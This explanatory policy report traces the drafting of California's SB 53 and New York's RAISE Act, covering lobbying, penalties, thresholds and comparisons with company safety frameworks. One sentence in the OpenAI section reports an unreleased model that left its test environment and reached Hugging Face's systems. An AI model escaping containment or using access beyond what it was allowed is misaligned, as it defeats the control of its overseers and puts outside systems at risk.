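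Arnold, Bullock and colleagues (2025) at the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, wanted to go further. In *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report*, they argued that the law should protect people who disclose a risk to public safety even if the company has broken neither a law nor its own policy. This would let an employee safely report a danger that the company's framework had not anticipated. They also recommended a clear reporting process or hotline.

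The group proposed an incident reporting system, like those in aviation and medicine, for harm that appears after release. Developers would have to report certain incidents, and users could report them voluntarily. The group advised the state to define reportable incidents narrowly at first, because earlier systems in other fields had collected so many reports that officials struggled to find the important ones. Officials could widen the definition as they learned more. Such systems can be expensive, and a federal one for cyber incidents is estimated to cost billions of dollars over ten years. Studies of reports on vaccine side effects have also found that compliance can be poor even where reporting is compulsory.

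### Which developers a law should cover

Bommasani and colleagues compared four ways to decide which developers a law should cover: by features of the company, such as headcount; by the cost of building the model; by the model's performance on tests; or by its impact, such as the number of users. They recommended starting from the law's purpose. If legislators want to protect start-ups, an exemption based on headcount or revenue makes sense. If they want to prevent misuse of dangerous abilities, test results are a better guide.

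Practical problems complicate that choice. Unlike training compute, test results are available only once a model exists, and impact can be measured only after release. A law that relied on the number of users could hardly regulate how a developer handles its training data, because the training would already be over. Outsiders also need a way to check whether a company is covered. The group mentioned an earlier New York AI law under which companies decided for themselves whether they were covered, and many did nothing.

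On compute, the group agreed with much of Newsom's criticism of SB 1047. It said legislators should not set thresholds by training compute alone, partly because training keeps getting more efficient and newer models also improve by using more computing power when they answer a question. If legislators used it at all, it might work best as an easy first filter to find the models that need a closer look. The group was also wary of generic measures of company size, since a small company such as China's DeepSeek can build a very influential model. SB 53's revenue threshold could exempt such a company from writing a framework.

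### What the group left to legislators

Bommasani and colleagues described bills in New York and Illinois that combined published safety and security protocols with annual outside audits, but said they were not arguing for or against any bill. They did not propose a licence for frontier models, a ban on releasing dangerous ones, or a duty of reasonable care like the one in SB 1047. They also set no capability threshold and did not say how much risk is acceptable.

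Readers of the draft disagreed about what this restraint meant. In CalMatters (2025), Jonathan Mehta Stein of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, an advocacy group, complained that the draft mainly urged the state to wait and see. The Transparency Coalition, in *California posts surprisingly promising AI Working Group draft report*, thought it made a persuasive case for acting now. The text gives some support to both readings, because the group warned that the opportunity to regulate might not last but left legislators to turn its principles into rules. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had endorsed SB 1047, told CalMatters that the draft was progress but he wanted more specific proposals.

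The lack of detail may have helped the report win praise from both CCIA and Senator Wiener, which was rare for a document on frontier AI in California. CCIA, the industry association that had fought SB 1047, praised the group for surveying existing laws and so helping to avoid duplicate regulation. Wiener also praised the draft, and said his office was considering which recommendations to include in SB 53, then a narrower bill.

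The group received more than 60 comments and summarised the criticisms without naming the critics. It said it disagreed with many of the criticisms but did not answer each one. Some commenters thought the comparison with tobacco and oil was unfair, because AI companies already publish frameworks and system cards and invite outsiders to attack their models. In the final version, the group says it did not mean to suggest that AI companies have the same motives as tobacco and oil companies. Its argument does not depend on bad motives, since a well-meaning company can also misjudge a risk that nobody else can check.

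CDT warned of "transparency-washing", in which companies make token disclosures that change nothing. The working group replied that public disclosure allows journalists, researchers and officials to apply pressure together, especially if the government has a concrete plan for using the information. The group did not provide such a plan, so its reply depends on what the state does with the documents.

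Other comments led to clearer changes in the final text, or at least matched them. CDT had asked the group to address the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech, and the final version added a discussion of it. Courts are more likely to uphold a disclosure rule if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial". A list of the tests a developer has run fits that description more easily than the developer's opinion on whether a catastrophe is likely. Arnold and colleagues had warned against safe harbors that limit liability for harm, and the group clarified that it meant safe harbors for independent researchers, not AI companies.

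The group also strengthened its criticism of compute thresholds, added the latest evidence on weapons risks and paid more attention to models that developers use internally. It compared internal use to biological research, where regulations apply inside the laboratory whether or not anyone releases a product.

When Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, the three co-leads said in a joint statement that the law "moves us towards" the principles of transparency and "trust but verify" (*Governor Newsom signs SB 53*, Governor Newsom's office, 2025). "Moves us towards" was accurate, since the law made disclosure compulsory for large developers but did not require an outside audit.

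## How SB 53's framework duty was drafted

For the first half of 2025, SB 53 did not require anyone to write a safety framework. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) describes Wiener's early text as largely a whistleblower law for people who work at AI companies. Some safety advocates were disappointed that he had left out SB 1047's reporting and audit requirements. The state Senate passed this version 37–0 on May 28, three weeks before the working group published its final report.

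Wiener added the framework duty on July 8, while the bill was in the Assembly. A committee strengthened it on July 16, and a rewrite on September 5 weakened much of what the committee had done. Legislative staff explained many of these changes in writing, so some provisions can be traced to company documents and others to lobbying.

### The July 8 text

Wiener waited for the working group's report before expanding the bill. Shortly before he expanded it, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposal that would have largely stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws.

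The July 8 text applied to any developer that had used more than 10^26 operations to train a model. The developer had to write, implement and publish a safety and security protocol, the name Wiener had used in SB 1047. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), which staff wrote for the July 16 hearing, sets out the text. The protocol had to describe nine matters "in specific detail". These included the developer's tests for catastrophic risk, its safeguards, its security for unreleased weights, and how far outsiders could reproduce its assessments, but not capability thresholds.

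The bill set no standard of care and did not ban the release of dangerous models. When Wiener announced the amendments, he ended one message with "No liability". He also called the text a "working draft", invited comments, and left the penalty amount blank.

The advocacy groups Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill. In a letter to the committee, Secure AI Project and its allies said the protocol's requirements on internal use and cybersecurity "directly mirror" the working group's recommendations. They said other requirements mirrored the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the academic checklist that the working group had relied on, but did not specify which requirements.

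The sponsors cited company practice as a source for the duty as a whole. They said it was in line with commitments that companies had already made, and called its demands "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". Senator Wiener's office named Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as developers that had promised to test their models and establish safety protocols, and said that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments". This is good evidence that Wiener set out to turn company promises into law, but it does not connect any of the nine matters to a particular company's framework.

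### Capability thresholds

A week later, the committee said the July 8 text focused too much on how developers test for risks and too little on what their models can do. It quoted two company documents to show what was missing. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro reported that the model had passed an "early warning alert threshold" for cyberattacks, and that later versions might reach the critical level within months. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini described its models as "on the cusp" of the company's High threshold for biological threats.

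The committee noted that both companies had framed their findings around thresholds. It called thresholds "ubiquitous" and added that outside experts can check a developer's report by testing the model against the same threshold.

Wiener accepted an amendment requiring a protocol to state the thresholds a developer uses to identify dangerous capabilities or catastrophic risk, how the developer will assess whether a model has reached them, and what it will do if one has. Under the July 8 text, a developer could have described its trials with novices at length without saying which result would make it act.

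This is the best-documented case in SB 53 of legislators borrowing from company practice. The committee named two companies, quoted their documents and wrote the practice into the bill. The amendment allowed for "multiple tiered thresholds", which OpenAI already had in its High and Critical levels. But the committee took both quotations from the working group's report, so it may not have studied the companies' frameworks directly. "Ubiquitous" was also an exaggeration, since three of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison had no thresholds.

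If a model crossed one of its developer's thresholds for the first time, the committee's version would have required the developer to report it to the Attorney General as a critical safety incident. This went further than the companies' own practice, which was to announce such events in system cards, when and how they chose. The September rewrite removed this requirement.

### The revenue test and Anthropic's proposal

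The committee also limited the bill to developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue, noting that Anthropic had recently referred to that figure. On July 7, the day before the new text of SB 53 appeared, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) had proposed a disclosure law that a state, Congress or an international body could adopt. The company gave two example thresholds from its internal discussions, $100 million in revenue and $1 billion a year in research or capital spending, and asked start-ups for their views. The committee used only the revenue threshold.

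The committee presented the revenue test as a response to the working group's doubts about compute thresholds, but the group had also warned against relying on company size. The committee followed Anthropic's example on company size instead of the group's advice.

Anthropic's proposal resembled SB 53 in many other ways. The company wanted developers to publish a "Secure Development Framework", which it described as similar to its own Responsible Scaling Policy and the policies of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. The longer version, *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, would require companies to "develop and follow" this document. Last Week in AI Policy's *Anthropic Unveils Transparency Rules for Frontier AI Models* (2025) summarises the proposal's rules on redactions, penalties and correcting violations. The table compares the proposal with the bill before and after the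 committee's amendments.

| | Anthropic, July 7 | SB 53, July 8 | SB 53 after July 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Largest developers, judged by a mix of compute, cost, test results, revenue and research spending | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same, with revenue above $100 million |
| Framework | Publish and follow | Publish and implement | Same, with capability thresholds |
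| Report at release | System card summarising tests, results and safeguards | Transparency report with results of risk assessments | Same, with any thresholds reached |
| False statements | Ban on lying about compliance with the framework | Ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk and its management | Ban extended to compliance with the protocol |
| Certification | Company certifies that it follows its framework | None | None |
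| Time to correct a violation | 30 days | None | 30 days for a first minor violation |
| Incident reports | Not among the core proposals | Within 15 days | Same, and within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

The July 8 text probably drew little from Anthropic's proposal, which was published only one day earlier, unless Anthropic had already shared its ideas privately. Both also clearly drew on SB 1047.

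The changes after July 16 more strongly suggest Anthropic's influence. Besides the revenue test, the committee added a ban on false statements about a developer's compliance with its own protocol and a 30-day period for correcting minor violations, both of which Anthropic had proposed nine days earlier. The ban matches Anthropic's proposal especially closely. Anthropic reasoned that existing whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, so making it illegal to lie about compliance would protect people who report those lies. But the committee credited Anthropic only with the revenue figure, and trade associations had also asked for time to correct violations.

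One part of Anthropic's proposal was stricter than anything in SB 53. It would have required companies to certify their own compliance publicly. Anthropic already made disclosures voluntarily, but it argued for a law because developers could otherwise withdraw theirs as models became more powerful.

By June 2026, Anthropic's preferred revenue threshold had risen to $500 million, the same as in the final text of SB 53. Anthropic (2026) recommended covering developers that earned more than this from AI or spent over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. That rule could cover a start-up with $50 million in revenue and a $2 billion research budget, though SB 53 does not require such a company to have a framework.

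### The September 5 rewrite

Legislators rewrote the bill a week before the Assembly voted on it. The floor analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), lists 13 changes, most of which narrowed the bill. The following changes affected the framework duty most.

| | After the July 16 amendments | September 5 text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the document | Safety and security protocol | Frontier AI framework |
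| Level of detail | Describe each matter "in specific detail" | Describe how the developer "approaches" each matter |
| Revenue threshold | $100 million | $500 million, including affiliates |
| Developers below the revenue threshold | No duties | Basic report at release; incident reports |
| Audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Assessments of risk from internal use | Published on the developer's website | Summaries sent confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services |
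| Updating which developers are covered | Attorney General can issue regulations | Department of Technology can only make recommendations to legislators |

In September, legislators removed both the requirement for protocols to be "in specific detail" and the audits. The two changes compound each other. The auditor would have reported on whether a developer had followed its protocol and on any passages too unclear to tell, so a developer with a vague protocol would have faced an awkward report every year.

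The September text lowered the maximum penalty only for the worst repeat offenders. In July the committee had created several tiers. An unknowing violation that endangered nobody, such as publishing a report late by mistake, carried a penalty of at most $10,000, and a developer could avoid the penalty by correcting a first violation within 30 days. The $10 million maximum applied only to repeated, knowing violations that created a serious danger. The September text has one maximum of $1 million, with the amount depending on severity. That left the maximum unchanged for a first knowing and dangerous violation and raised it for everything else.

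Some of the changes made the bill broader or stronger. Developers with less revenue went from having no duties to having a few. Legislators added several topics for the framework to cover, such as internal governance, and required large developers to "comply with" the framework as well as implement it. They kept the capability thresholds but loosened the wording.

### What the trade associations asked for

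The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in its second analysis, *SB 53* (2025), prepared for a hearing on September 11, that the bill had been narrowed "to address opposition concerns". Most of the organised opposition came from trade associations. CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet, which represents technology companies, opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. In July they sent a letter with a long list of requests, many of which match the September text.

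They objected to describing protocols "in specific detail", and legislators removed the phrase. They wanted to let developers rely on existing model cards with high-level summaries of their tests. The September text asks for summaries and lets a developer put its transparency report in a system card or model card. They thought the Attorney General should not decide which developers the law covered, and legislators took that power away. They found the separate definitions of "catastrophic risk" and "dangerous capability" confusing, and legislators merged the two. They did not want contractors to count as employees under the whistleblower rules, and the new text left them out.

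In their September letter, the associations thanked legislators for changing the level of detail in the framework. The letter and the committee's explanation are strong evidence that industry lobbying shaped the final wording. The associations' requests account for more of the text than Anthropic's influence does, though Anthropic's is easier to notice because the committee named the company.

Their argument against detail was partly convincing. They compared publishing cybersecurity practices to a bank posting its camera locations and guard routines online. They also worried that a developer would have to keep using a safeguard named in its protocol after finding a better one. But the July text already let developers redact material for security reasons and change their protocols if they published the new version and a justification within 30 days. The bank comparison also doesn't apply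 to detailed descriptions of how a developer tests for biological risk, at least when the description wouldn't help an attacker.

The associations got only some of the changes they wanted. They wanted the law to depend on a model's risk instead of the developer's size, and cited the working group's warning about DeepSeek. They asked for at least 60 days to correct violations, but the September text dropped even the 30 days that the committee had offered. They complained that a company could now face a $1 million fine for a paperwork error. They also did not get a clear statement that developers are not responsible for models that unrelated companies have substantially modified.

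It is less clear who persuaded legislators to drop the audits or raise the revenue threshold to $500 million. The associations wrote their July letter before the committee added audits, and the passages the committee quotes from the letters contain no request for either change, though the committee listed both among the concessions to opponents. In July, it had acknowledged that there were few qualified AI auditors, so it delayed the audits until 2030. But it had also compared a system without audits to letting students grade their own exams.

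The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, also opposed the bill. Chamber of Progress called the definition of catastrophic risk vague and the protocols too burdensome for start-ups. It also criticised a $100 million threshold for computing costs that was in SB 1047 but not in the July 8 text of SB 53.

The bill's supporters were more varied. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), they included the University of California, the California Federation of Labor Unions, the children's media group Common Sense Media, and AI safety organisations such as Redwood Research. AI News' *Anthropic Backs California's AI Safety Bill SB 53, Breaking with Tech Opposition* reports that Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who had opposed SB 1047, praised SB 53 in August for its "measure of legislative restraint". Legislators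 had not yet removed the audits when he said this.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on September 8, three days after the rewrite. KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first large AI company to do so. In its letter to legislators, Anthropic wrote that the requirements would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". It argued that without a law, competition could lead developers to cut back on safety and disclosure.

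A year earlier, Anthropic had warned that a law requiring only publication would let companies declare very weak practices. SB 53 partly addresses that objection, because a large developer can be penalized for breaking its own framework. But a developer can still write an undemanding framework and follow it. In 2025 Anthropic gave more weight to the danger of rigid government standards, which it called "especially counterproductive" because methods for testing models become outdated within months.

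OpenAI instead asked California to treat a developer as compliant with state rules if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI developers or a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, made the request in an August 11 letter to Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), which did not mention SB 53 by name. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the European code, and had committed to let a federal centre evaluate its models for national security risks, so it could have met California's requirements largely through commitments it was already making. Lehane argued that federal agencies can run tests needing classified information or security expertise that a state does not have.

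The September text contains a much narrower provision. It lets the Office of Emergency Services recognise federal laws, regulations or guidance as an alternative only if they are at least as strict as SB 53 and aim to address catastrophic risk. The committee thought this might lead to a national incident-reporting standard. Signing the European code or a voluntary agreement with a federal agency does not qualify. Legislators may have had OpenAI's letter in mind, but the committee does not mention it.

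The committee's lists of supporters and opponents do not include OpenAI, although Goryachev (2026), a technology commentator, says the company opposed the bill. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to the monitoring of models during training and evaluation. The request came after one of its unreleased models had left a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, linked the request to the company's security failures.

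Meta did not register a position on SB 53 either, even though Wiener's office had named it among the companies whose promises the bill would codify. In 2024, Meta had objected to the burden SB 1047 would place on developers of open-source models. The trade associations raised a similar concern about SB 53 when they asked legislators to limit developers' responsibility for models that others modify.

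### Passage and signature

The Assembly passed the September 5 text on September 12, by 45 votes to 7, according to the Senate's analysts. Newsom signed it on September 29. In his signing statement, he said California had shown it could protect its communities while the AI industry continued to thrive, and that the law struck that balance.

*California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025), a client note from the law firm O'Melveny, says the act reflects the findings of the report Newsom had requested. The duty to disclose does reflect them, but the September rewrite removed the audits that the committee had added to apply the report's "trust but verify" principle. Newsom had also called for "severe consequences for bad actors" when he vetoed SB 1047, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described SB 53's penalties as "much more lenient" than those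 in the vetoed bill.

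## How New York's RAISE Act came to share California's text

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act on June 12, 2025, almost four weeks before Senator Wiener added a framework duty to SB 53. Much of the act's wording came from California's vetoed SB 1047. In December, Governor Hochul signed the act after legislators agreed to replace most of it with the text of SB 53, which had become law in California.

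### The act that legislators passed

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores sponsored the act. The version that passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), applied to "large developers", defined as companies that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train such models. A frontier model was one trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a computing cost of more than $100 million.

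Legislators also covered some much smaller models made by knowledge distillation, in which a developer uses a large model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar abilities. A model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if its computing cost more than $5 million, however few operations it took. A start-up that spent $8 million distilling another company's model would have been exempt, because its total spending was below $100 million. The clause mainly stopped large developers from releasing smaller versions of their own models without a safety and security protocol.

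A large developer had to publish and implement this protocol before deploying a frontier model. The protocol had to describe the developer's safeguards, its cybersecurity and, "in detail", how it tested for an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The tests had to consider what could happen if someone modified the model, ran it with more computing power or combined it with other software. The protocol did not have to include capability thresholds. The developer had to keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat its tests, but did not have to publish those records.

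Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, that a developer's model caused or materially enabled. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that, without meaningful human intervention, did something that would be a serious crime if a human did it. Harm inflicted by another person counted only if the developer had contributed substantially to it, could have foreseen that person's conduct as a probable consequence, and could reasonably have prevented it.

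Developers could not deploy a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. "Deploy" included a developer's own use of the model, except for development, evaluation or legal compliance. A company would therefore have broken the law by using a model that posed such a risk for its own bookkeeping, even if it never released the model.

The Attorney General could seek a court order and penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one. Unlike the main penalty in SB 1047, which required actual harm or an imminent threat, these penalties did not depend on any harm.

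In other respects the two texts are very similar. Both use the phrase "materially enabled", price computing at average cloud rates when training begins, and require developers to make senior personnel responsible for compliance. Both also require developers to keep the full protocol for as long as the model is in use plus five years, and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. These matches are strong evidence that New York's drafters worked from SB 1047 or a closely related text. They left out SB 1047's duty of reasonable care and its shutdown requirement, and gave a specific number for "mass casualties".

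### Audits and whistleblowers

Accounts differ on whether the act, as the legislature passed it, required outside audits. A client note from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), lists an annual independent audit among the act's requirements, but the text the legislature passed contains no such duty. The note also lists a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which first appeared in the December agreement, so the firm seems to have combined different versions of the act.

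The annual audits that California's working group described in the New York bill probably come from an earlier version of it. The Assembly committee that analysed SB 53 also cited an earlier version.

The act as passed did not protect whistleblowers either. The first print of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* had a section called "Protections, rights and obligations of employees", but legislators removed it before the final vote. They had therefore dropped both provisions before Hochul negotiated changes to the act in December.

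### The agreement with Hochul

Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*, note that the act reached Hochul only in December, six months after it passed. By then Newsom had signed SB 53, so she had a finished alternative. According to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), she opened negotiations with a proposal that repeated SB 53 almost word for word. At first she treated it as her best offer, but legislators refused to weaken their bill that much. They eventually accepted California's text as the base and won several changes.

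In her approval message, Hochul wrote that the act imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She had a point about its standards, since legislators had not defined an "unreasonable" risk or "appropriate" safeguards, and a developer that misjudged either could have faced a $10 million penalty. The agreement removed these standards instead of defining them, and had developers describe their own.

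Hochul also wanted the two states to have similar rules. GRC Report's *New York Moves to Rein In Frontier AI* quotes her saying the law created "a unified benchmark" among leading technology states. The industry group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment with California as a way to reduce "patchwork policy", the problem OpenAI had raised when it opposed SB 1047.

The table compares the passed act with SB 53 and with the text that New York adopted in the end.

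| | Passed RAISE Act | SB 53 | Amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required document | Safety and security protocol | Frontier AI framework | Frontier AI framework |
| Developers who must write it | Those with over $100 million in training costs | Those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Same as SB 53 |
| Capability thresholds | Not required | Required | Required |
| Deploying a model with an unreasonable risk | Banned | No ban | No ban |
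| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Recipient of incident reports | Attorney General and the state's homeland security division | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Registration and fees | None | None | Required of large frontier developers |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

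The sponsors' biggest losses were the ban on deployment and the test based on training costs. City & State New York pointed out that many AI developers raise large sums from investors while earning little. A developer with $50 million in revenue that spent $300 million training a frontier model would have needed a protocol under the act as passed, but needs no framework under the amended act.

The amended text requires a developer to describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model, but it does not require a particular decision. It also does not require a warning in the developer's safety plan, although City & State New York reported that the agreement replaced the ban with such a warning.

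Bores still counted the result as a success, saying that New York had shown SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety".

Gounardes introduced the chapter amendment, S8828, on January 8, 2026, and its Assembly counterpart was A9449. BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026) records that the Assembly passed it on March 11 and Hochul signed it on March 27. The amendment repealed the entire article that legislators had passed in June and replaced it with a new one.

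The amendment also moved the effective date to January 1, 2027. The act as first passed took effect 90 days after becoming law, which was March 19, 2026, counting from Hochul's signature. The stricter text was therefore technically in force for about a week before she signed the amendment.

### The two texts line by line

The amended act, as printed by the New York State Senate (2026), follows the enacted text of SB 53 that AGORA reproduces, including in its opening findings. Each legislature found that its state was "leading the world" in AI innovation, praised the state's "remarkable public and private universities", and listed wildfire forecasting among the benefits of AI. New York's legislators left out California's findings on the working group, whistleblowers and the need to avoid burdening smaller companies.

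The two laws' main definitions and the ten topics that a framework must address are the same in substance. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* is almost right in calling the required frameworks and transparency reports identical, but California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one.

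California's legislators had removed "in specific detail" from SB 53 after trade associations objected, so New York partly reversed a concession to industry. If a developer writes only that it protects unreleased weights with industry-standard security, it has arguably described an approach but explained very little about how it handles the problem. New York's Attorney General would have a better case that such a document was inadequate, although legislators did not define how much detail is enough.

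Developers must report critical safety incidents to New York within 72 hours, and that period can start once they know enough to reasonably believe one has occurred. California gives them 15 days from when they discover the incident. New York kept the deadline and the reasonable-belief trigger from the act as first passed, but dropped that version's broader list of incidents. Under that list, a developer might have had to report a theft of model weights if it clearly increased the risk of critical harm. In the amended act, as in California, the clause on model weights does not cover a theft that injures nobody.

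New York also gives officials more control over reports on internal use. In both states, large frontier developers must send summaries of their internal-use risk assessments every three months or on another reasonable schedule. A developer in California can specify that schedule itself, but in New York the office has to agree to it. The New York office can also share the summaries with other government bodies. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes using an existing financial-regulatory platform to share confidential safety reports securely between states.

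### The office in the Department of Financial Services

The new office is New York's largest addition to California's text. It can adopt rules to implement the act and can consider requiring developers to report or publish more, including after a critical safety incident. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable rulemaking power. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the department has been a leading cybersecurity regulator for almost a decade and may seek a similar role in AI.

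The office would probably struggle to restore the ban on risky deployments through rules alone. The amended act no longer sets a standard for how safe a model must be, and the examples legislators gave of these powers all concern information, such as sending frameworks to the office.

Large frontier developers must also file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. They must renew it every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or the information becomes out of date. The statement gives the company's names, addresses and contacts, and identifies anyone who owns at least 5% of a privately held company or at least 50% of a publicly traded one. Many large publicly traded companies may therefore have no owners to list.

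Large developers share the cost of running the office. A developer that fails to file a statement can face a civil penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, which is small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. But the office publishes a list of the developers that have filed, so outsiders can see which ones have not.

New York's main penalties are higher than California's for repeated violations. For five violations, a large developer could owe at most $5 million in California and $13 million in New York. The act as originally passed would have allowed up to $130 million for the same violations and let the Attorney General seek a court order, whereas the amended penalty clause provides only for monetary penalties.

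New York did not adopt California's whistleblower chapter. It exempted Empire AI, a research computing consortium, and academic research at the state's accredited universities.

### Company practice at second hand

The act New York passed in June 2025 shows little sign that its drafters copied company frameworks directly, though several had been public well before then. It did not even require capability thresholds. California's Assembly committee took those from company practice in July, and they reached New York only when Hochul brought SB 53 into the negotiations.

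The passed act made one general reference to company practice, requiring developers to account for changes in "industry best practices" when they reviewed their protocols each year. It did not name a company or specify a practice, so the reference shows that legislators expected companies to develop better methods, not that legislators had copied any.

The registration, ownership disclosure and fee requirements that New York added do not come from company frameworks either. They look more like the way a state supervises financial firms.

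California may have taken some of the shared wording from New York. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it, required an incident report to give the date, the reasons the incident qualified and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. SB 53 asks for the same three things in almost the same words, and the reporting duty was added to it several weeks after the New York vote. The match is weak evidence of copying, however, because American lawyers use "short and plain statement" in other contexts and both states had drawn on SB 1047.

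### Preparing for January 2027

In early 2026, Hochul announced plans for an Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). National Law Review's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* (2026) describes the office's remit as covering the RAISE Act and the state's other AI and digital technology laws. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reports that the office hired its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, in September. Gilman, previously head of compliance at the AI security company Theta Lake, became deputy director in charge of implementing the RAISE Act.

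Large frontier developers have until January 1, 2027 to register with DIGIT, according to EconoTimes. The Attorney General's enforcement unit will also handle other subjects, including data privacy, digital scams and online safety, according to *Here's What My Office Did This Week* (James, 2026). The Attorney General's office has also publicised a portal for technology workers who want to report dangerous AI development, although the RAISE Act does not protect them.

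The federal government may try to block the law. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reported that President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws a week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. The order set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and Davis Wright Tremaine considers both the New York and California laws possible prime targets. The complaint that state AI laws form a patchwork has continued even though the two states share a text, and a White House official repeated it to Spangler in September.

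Some New York politicians already want to go further. In May, Gounardes introduced a bill that would make the office set minimum standards for frontier AI frameworks by July 1, 2028 (New York State Senate, 2026). In September, Hochul said that the state could look into an AI "kill switch", an idea similar to the shutdown requirement in SB 1047. A proposal in November was more ambitious than Gounardes's bill. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that the proposal would require independent audits by state-licensed auditors and could limit the computing power that AI companies use.

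## What a framework must contain, compared with company practice

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" ten matters (section 22757.12(a)).

Drafters could only have copied company documents that existed while they were writing the bill in mid-2025. The three most important were version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025), version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), and version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (February 2025). Version 3.0 of the Google framework came out too late to be a source, on September 22, 2025, more than two weeks after the final rewrite of the bill.

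METR's comparison of twelve company frameworks shows how common most of these practices were by December 2025. It includes a few documents that companies updated after the bill passed, and it gives no counts for outside standards, incident response or internal use. METR had published an earlier edition in March 2025, so drafters already had a summary of company practice.

The table treats an item as copied only if the legislative record names a company document as the source. The other items resemble company practice in wording, resemble it only in function, or are new.

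| Item in SB 53 | Frameworks with a similar element, out of 12 | Relation to company practice |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Outside standards | No count | New as a duty covering the whole framework |
| 2. Capability thresholds | 9 | Copied, with named sources |
| 3. Mitigations | 12 | Similar in function; the link to thresholds came with item 2 |
| 4. Review before release or extensive internal use | 9 (conditions for halting deployment) | Similar in function only |
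| 5. Third parties | No separate count | Similar in function only |
| 6. Updating | 12 | Similar in function only |
| 7. Security of model weights | 11 | Similar in wording, but the match is short |
| 8. Incident response | No count | Similar in function only |
| 9. Internal governance | 12 (accountability) | Similar in function only |
| 10. Risks from internal use | No count | Similar in wording |

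Only the threshold item has a named company source, but drafters probably did not invent the other items. All twelve companies had some safeguards, some form of oversight and some plan to update their frameworks, and SB 1047 had addressed many of the same topics.

### Outside standards

Under the first item, a developer must describe how it approaches incorporating "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices" into its framework. Legislators did not name any standard or require developers to meet one. The July 8 list of nine matters, given in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, contained nothing similar. That version of the bill mentioned "widely accepted national and international standards" only as something the Attorney General should reflect when updating the definition of a large developer.

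In mid-2025 the companies used outside standards mainly for computer security. Anthropic planned to align its security with a long list of them, including NIST 800-53, a US government catalogue of security controls, and SOC 2, a common type of security audit. OpenAI also named both. Google used the security levels in a report by RAND, a research organisation, but adopted the report's principles and not its specific measures.

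The three companies had no common standard for deciding when a model had become dangerous. All of them measured how much a model would help someone make a weapon, but they used different baselines. OpenAI, for example, compared its models with the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic used the online resources available in 2023. A developer could accurately write in its framework that there was no consensus on how to test for biological risk.

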